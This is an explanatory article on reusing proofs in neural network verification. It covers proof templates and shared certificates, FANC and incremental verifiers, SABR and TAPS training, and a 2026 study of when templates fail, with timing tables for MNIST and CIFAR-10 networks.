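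A simpler way to save time is to stop at the first failed proof when checking whether an image withstands every patch. The algorithm instead attempts every proof and combines the results at the end. Only 29% of CIFAR-10 images passed on the seven-layer network, so stopping early might well have saved more time there than templates did.

Extra templates made patch verification slower. On the seven-layer MNIST network, using four templates per layer, one for each quarter of the image, raised the match rate from 94.1% to 95.0% but increased the time per image from 1.11 to 3.49 seconds. Verification without templates took 2.14 seconds per image in that test.

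Fischer and colleagues calculated how much faster verification of the seven-layer MNIST network would be if every patch matched. At layer 2 the limit was a speed-up of 2.51, and they achieved 1.83. At layer 4 the limit was 1.56 and they achieved 1.49, so better templates could add almost nothing there. In the same measurements, the overhead at layer 2 was about 5% of the ordinary time. The first layer took 22% of the time instead of one seventh, so the formula somewhat overestimates the speed-up from early templates.

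### Results for geometric changes

The gains were larger for geometric changes. One test on the seven-layer MNIST network combined rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction with contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1%. The 2022 paper describes splitting the rotation into r pieces, each with its own proof, but Das and colleagues count r³ specifications per image, as if all three ranges were split. The running time grows steeply, which fits their count better.

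| r | Specifications per image | Images proved | Specifications matched | Time without template | Time with one template | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 73% | 73.1% | 3.06 s | 1.87 s | 1.6 |
| 6 | 216 | 91% | 91.0% | 9.29 s | 3.81 s | 2.4 |
| 8 | 512 | 93% | 94.2% | 20.64 s | 7.48 s | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 95% | 94.9% | 38.50 s | 13.38 s | 2.9 |

Finer splitting makes more images provable but multiplies the work. Reuse helps most here because smaller pieces match the template more often, which spreads the work of creating it over more pieces.

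Extra templates did help when the range was wide. For rotations of up to 40 degrees either way, split into 200 pieces, one template matched 38.0% of the pieces and cut the time from 11.79 to 9.15 seconds. Three templates, centred on different angles, matched 58.5% and took 8.34 seconds. A single template around the upright digit misses many cases because a digit turned by 40 degrees can be far from the upright one, whereas a patched image keeps most of its original pixels. Only 15% of the images were provable over the whole range of rotations.

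All these templates were used on the image they came from. Fischer and colleagues also observed subsumption between different images, which would allow a user to build templates once and reuse them. The 2022 paper gives no match rates or running times for templates shared between images.

### Convolutional networks and larger networks

Fischer and colleagues expected the method to work less well on convolutional networks, the standard design for images. An abstraction can fit inside a template only if the template has some width in every neuron where the abstraction does. A fully connected layer spreads a change in any pixel to all neurons, but a convolutional layer spreads it only to nearby ones. Matches may therefore occur only in a late layer that pools information from the whole image, when there is little work left to skip.

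This argument applies to templates that vary only some of the pixels. A template that varies every pixel has width nearly everywhere from the start. The more likely problem is that this width is too small, because a patch changes a few neurons by a lot and the template lets each change only a little. This mismatch would also last longer in a convolutional network. The paper has no experiments on convolutional networks and leaves other ways of creating templates for future work.

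The paper predicts that the potential gains will grow as verifiers become able to handle larger networks. The formula supports this if matches keep occurring at the same early layer, because a deeper network then has more layers left to skip. The experiments offer only a limited test of the prediction. Going from seven layers of 200 neurons to nine layers of 500 raised the patch speed-up on MNIST from 1.9 to 2.0 but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 1.3 to 1.2.

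## What later studies found about reusing proofs, 2022 to 2026

Shared certificates save time when a network stays fixed, but developers often change a network after training. They may quantize it by storing its weights at lower precision, or prune it by deleting the smallest weights. A verifier then normally has to start again. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presented FANC, a tool that carries templates over from the original network to these approximate versions.

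### Carrying templates to a changed network

The proof behind a template depends on the later layers of the original network, so it may not hold for the new one. FANC therefore adjusts the template. It passes the unaltered image through the first k layers of the new network, puts a small Box around the resulting point, and enlarges the template to include that Box. It then runs the verifier once from layer k to the output. If this proof fails, FANC discards the template, so the method stays sound. Between 28% and 85% of templates survived quantization, depending on the network and the precision.

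Ugare and colleagues tested two fully connected and two convolutional networks with up to 8,960 neurons, all with certified training against patches. On quantized networks, FANC ran up to 4.1 times faster than DeepZ alone, with a median of 1.55, excluding the time to build templates. With that time included, verifying the original network and one quantized version was between 0.99 and 2.35 times as fast as with DeepZ alone. The speed-up nearly disappears once the two networks differ too much. On the fully connected MNIST network, it stayed near 2.8 until 60% of the weights were removed, then dropped to 1.09 at 70%.

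Fischer and colleagues had expected templates to work less well on convolutional networks, and the FANC results support this. For 2×2 patches on quantized MNIST networks, templates matched 91% to 99% of cases in the fully connected network, with speed-ups of 2.2 to 2.6 times. In the convolutional network, they matched 68% to 71% of cases, with speed-ups of 1.3 to 1.4 times.

### Reusing case splits

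Complete verifiers usually rely on branch and bound. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier picks a ReLU, treats its active and inactive cases separately, and keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, introduced IVAN, which reuses the tree of splits when the weights change slightly. It removes splits that helped little the first time and starts the new proof from the cases that remain. In the paper's small worked example, this cuts bound calculations from nine to three. The average speed-up was 2.4 times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and 3.8 times on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with a maximum of 43 times.

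*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool that uses the same tree to check the cases most likely to contain a counterexample first. It ranks cases by their depth in the tree and by how far the earlier bounds fell short. Across 15 altered networks, its average speed-up over ordinary branch and bound ranged from 1.7 to 36 times, compared with 1.6 to 3.6 times for IVAN. The extra gain came almost entirely from false properties, where one counterexample ends the search. Olive took about as long as IVAN to prove true properties, which requires checking every case.

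Zhang and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier that starts from scratch each time, and found it at most 2.3 times as fast as ordinary branch and bound. The comparison probably understates its speed, because they ran it on CPUs although its developers designed it for GPUs.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), like the work on shared certificates, considers many specifications for one network. The verifier records combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that it has ruled out, and skips them later. This is sound if the new specification refines the old one, for example by covering a smaller part of the same input region. Templates have no such restriction on the input regions. Reusing the recorded combinations sped up verification by a factor of at most 1.9.

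### SABR and TAPS

How a network is trained has a large effect on how loose a verifier's abstractions become. Interval bound propagation (IBP) puts Box bounds for the whole input region into the loss, which makes a network easy to prove robust but less accurate. Projected gradient descent (PGD) training uses only the worst input that an attack finds. Fischer co-authored two methods that fall between these, SABR and TAPS. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, finds an adversarial input and computes Box bounds only for a small region around it. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, networks trained with SABR reached 62.8% certified accuracy and 79.2% ordinary accuracy, compared with 52.9% and 66.8% for IBP. With changes of up to 8/255, certified accuracy was almost the same for both, at about 35%. TAPS, by Mao and colleagues, computes Box bounds for the first part of the network, then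 runs an attack inside the resulting Box to estimate the worst output. The Box overestimates how bad the output can get and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. On TinyImageNet, networks trained with TAPS reached 22% certified accuracy, compared with 20.5% for SABR.

Neither method's training loss is a sound bound, so a verifier still has to prove robustness after training. For SABR, Müller and colleagues used a precise branch-and-bound verifier. When they used Box alone, certified accuracy fell quickly as they made the training regions smaller. They also counted the ReLUs that Box bounds could not prove active or inactive over the whole input region. On CIFAR-10, these were 1.2% of all ReLUs after IBP training, 3.7% after SABR and 65.5% after PGD.

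### Why some proofs can't be shared

In August 2026, Das and colleagues used these unsettled ReLUs to explain when templates fail. Das's co-authors include Singh, who worked on the shared certificates paper, and both of Singh's co-authors on FANC.

A neuron is stable for a given case if the interval of its possible values before the ReLU lies entirely at or above zero, or entirely at or below it. The ReLU then either leaves every value unchanged or turns every value into zero. A neuron whose interval runs from −0.1 to 0.2, for example, is unstable. If a neuron is unstable for any case that a template covers, it is also unstable for the template, because the template's interval must contain the case's interval.

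Suppose 50 cases each make two neurons unstable in a layer of 200, and no two cases share an unstable neuron. Only 1% of the layer is unstable in each case, so each may be easy to prove. But a template that covers all 50 cases has at least 100 unstable neurons, half the layer. The verifier has to approximate each of them, so its bounds may become too loose for a proof. Several smaller templates would avoid this but add overhead.

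Das and colleagues measure this with jointly stable neurons, the share of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a fraction p of the cases. In the example, the measure is 50% at p = 100%, which is the largest share of neurons that could stay stable in a template covering every case. At lower values of p, the measure can overstate how many neurons a template could keep stable. At p = 98% it rises to 100%, because each neuron is unstable in at most one of the 50 cases, yet a template for 49 of them would have at least 98 unstable neurons.

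They applied the measure to networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 in six ways: ordinary training, PGD, SABR, TAPS, the certified patch training used in 2022, and CURE, which aims for robustness to several kinds of change at once. For 100 images per network, they checked 1,000 random changes of 1 to 30 pixels against one template. They also tested 2×2 patches and, on MNIST, the combined rotation, contrast and brightness changes from the 2022 paper.

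Match rates were generally higher after certified training than after ordinary or PGD training. On MNIST the gap was widest in the early layers, but on CIFAR-10 it persisted throughout the network. Results also varied among certified training methods. At layer 2 on MNIST, the template matched roughly 80% of cases for TAPS and under 60% for patch training. Trends were similar for patches and geometric changes, so the variation is not limited to few-pixel changes.

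Layers with more jointly stable neurons usually had more matches, but after ordinary or PGD training on CIFAR-10, the early layers had many jointly stable neurons and very few matches. Stability only determines which side of zero an interval is on, so a case can still fall outside the template because its values are too large. Das and colleagues conclude that joint stability "effectively explains" match rates. That seems a little strong given these exceptions, though the argument about what a template must contain still holds.

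### Timing the 2022 policy

The timing tests used attacks that can change any three pixels completely. An MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, far too many to check one by one, so two existing tools, Calzone and CoVerD, try to prove robustness for larger sets, some with 100 pixels or more. Each proof covers every set of three inside the larger set. Das and colleagues used each tool to generate 750,000 specifications per network, 75,000 for each of ten images. They ran each tool's specifications through both DeepZ and a Box verifier on 12 networks, for 48 comparisons.

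The 12 networks included none trained with SABR or TAPS, because the verifiers could prove far fewer of these specifications on those. This fits Müller and colleagues' finding that SABR's gains depend on a more precise verifier.

The fixed policy from 2022 places one template at layer 2 and one at layer 3. It made verification faster in 28 of the 48 comparisons, by up to 1.91 times, and slower in 19, by up to 14%. On CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary or PGD training, the reported match rate was 0.0% every time, and verification took about 10% longer than without templates. Fischer and colleagues had measured an overhead of about 5% for a template at layer 2, so unsuccessful checks at two layers would be expected to add roughly this much time.

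### Choosing templates by sampling

Das and colleagues' own tool, FastCert, tests whether templates are worth using before it uses them. For each image, it builds one, two or four templates at each candidate layer and checks 200 sample cases against them. It then compares the match rate with the break-even point, cL/(L − k), from the speed-up formula. In the earlier seven-layer example, that point rises from 14% at layer 2 to 35% at layer 5, because a match at a later layer skips less work. FastCert keeps the layers that pass and verifies without templates if none do. In Das and colleagues' tests, estimates of the match rate varied widely with fewer than about 150 samples and were fairly steady with 200.

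The table shows the results for Calzone's specifications with DeepZ. Speed-ups are relative to verification without templates.

| Network | Proved | Matched: fixed policy | Matched: FastCert | Speed-up: fixed policy | Speed-up: FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch training, medium | 92.4% | 57.8% | 85.2% | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| MNIST, patch training, large | 88.4% | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
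| MNIST, patch training, convolutional | 84.5% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| MNIST, CURE | 44.5% | 43.7% | 85.3% | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| MNIST, PGD | 92.6% | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 96.5% | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, patch training, medium | 97.6% | 43.1% | 60.9% | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10, patch training, large | 95.2% | 46.3% | 68.4% | 1.31 | 1.45 |
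| CIFAR-10, patch training, convolutional | 85.3% | 58.5% | 84.5% | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10, CURE | 94.8% | 3.5% | 31.5% | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 58.1% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 54.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The match rates are presumably shares of the provable specifications. They can't all be shares of the full 750,000, because every match is also a proof, and for CURE on MNIST, FastCert matched 85.3% although the verifier proved only 44.5%.

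The clearest case of a poor choice of templates is the PGD network on MNIST, where the fixed policy matched almost nothing and caused a slowdown, while FastCert matched 88.7% and produced a speedup. On the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, FastCert found no matches either and could only avoid most of the wasted work.

Over all 48 comparisons, FastCert was on average 1.13 times faster than the fixed policy. It was faster in 46, tied in one and slightly slower in one. The fixed policy was slower than ordinary verification in 19 comparisons, by an average of 10.1%. FastCert was slower than ordinary verification in only 7, all among those 19, by an average of 1.6%.

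FastCert measures the match rate directly instead of using jointly stable neurons. This is simpler and also identifies networks where stability is high but matches are rare.

The slowdowns are weak evidence against the 2022 paper's results, because Fischer and colleagues chose layers 2 and 3 for patches and geometric changes on networks with certified patch training, and did not claim that these layers would suit every network. The new specifications allow changes to 100 pixels scattered across an image, but on networks with patch training the fixed policy still ran at 0.99 to 1.91 times the original speed, so the earlier gains largely carried over to a new kind of attack. All the serious slowdowns were on networks trained in other ways. The timing tests don't isolate the effect of training, because the networks also varied in size and design.

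### How large the networks are

The networks in these timing tests had between 1,400 and 8,448 neurons. Verifiers now attempt much larger ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 competing tools. Its benchmarks include vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights in its standard form, compared with about 0.4 million in a seven-layer MNIST network of the kind used for templates. The winner, α,β-CROWN, entered every benchmark but did not necessarily prove every property in them.

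The competition also allows far more time per proof. Each benchmark can take up to six hours, enough for 100 specifications at 3.6 minutes each. Ladner and colleagues gave no extra points for finishing early. In Das and colleagues' tests, ordinary verification took only about 4 to 12 milliseconds per specification. Das and colleagues also tried the DeepPoly verifier, but considered it impractical for 750,000 specifications because it took eight times as long as DeepZ on one MNIST network.
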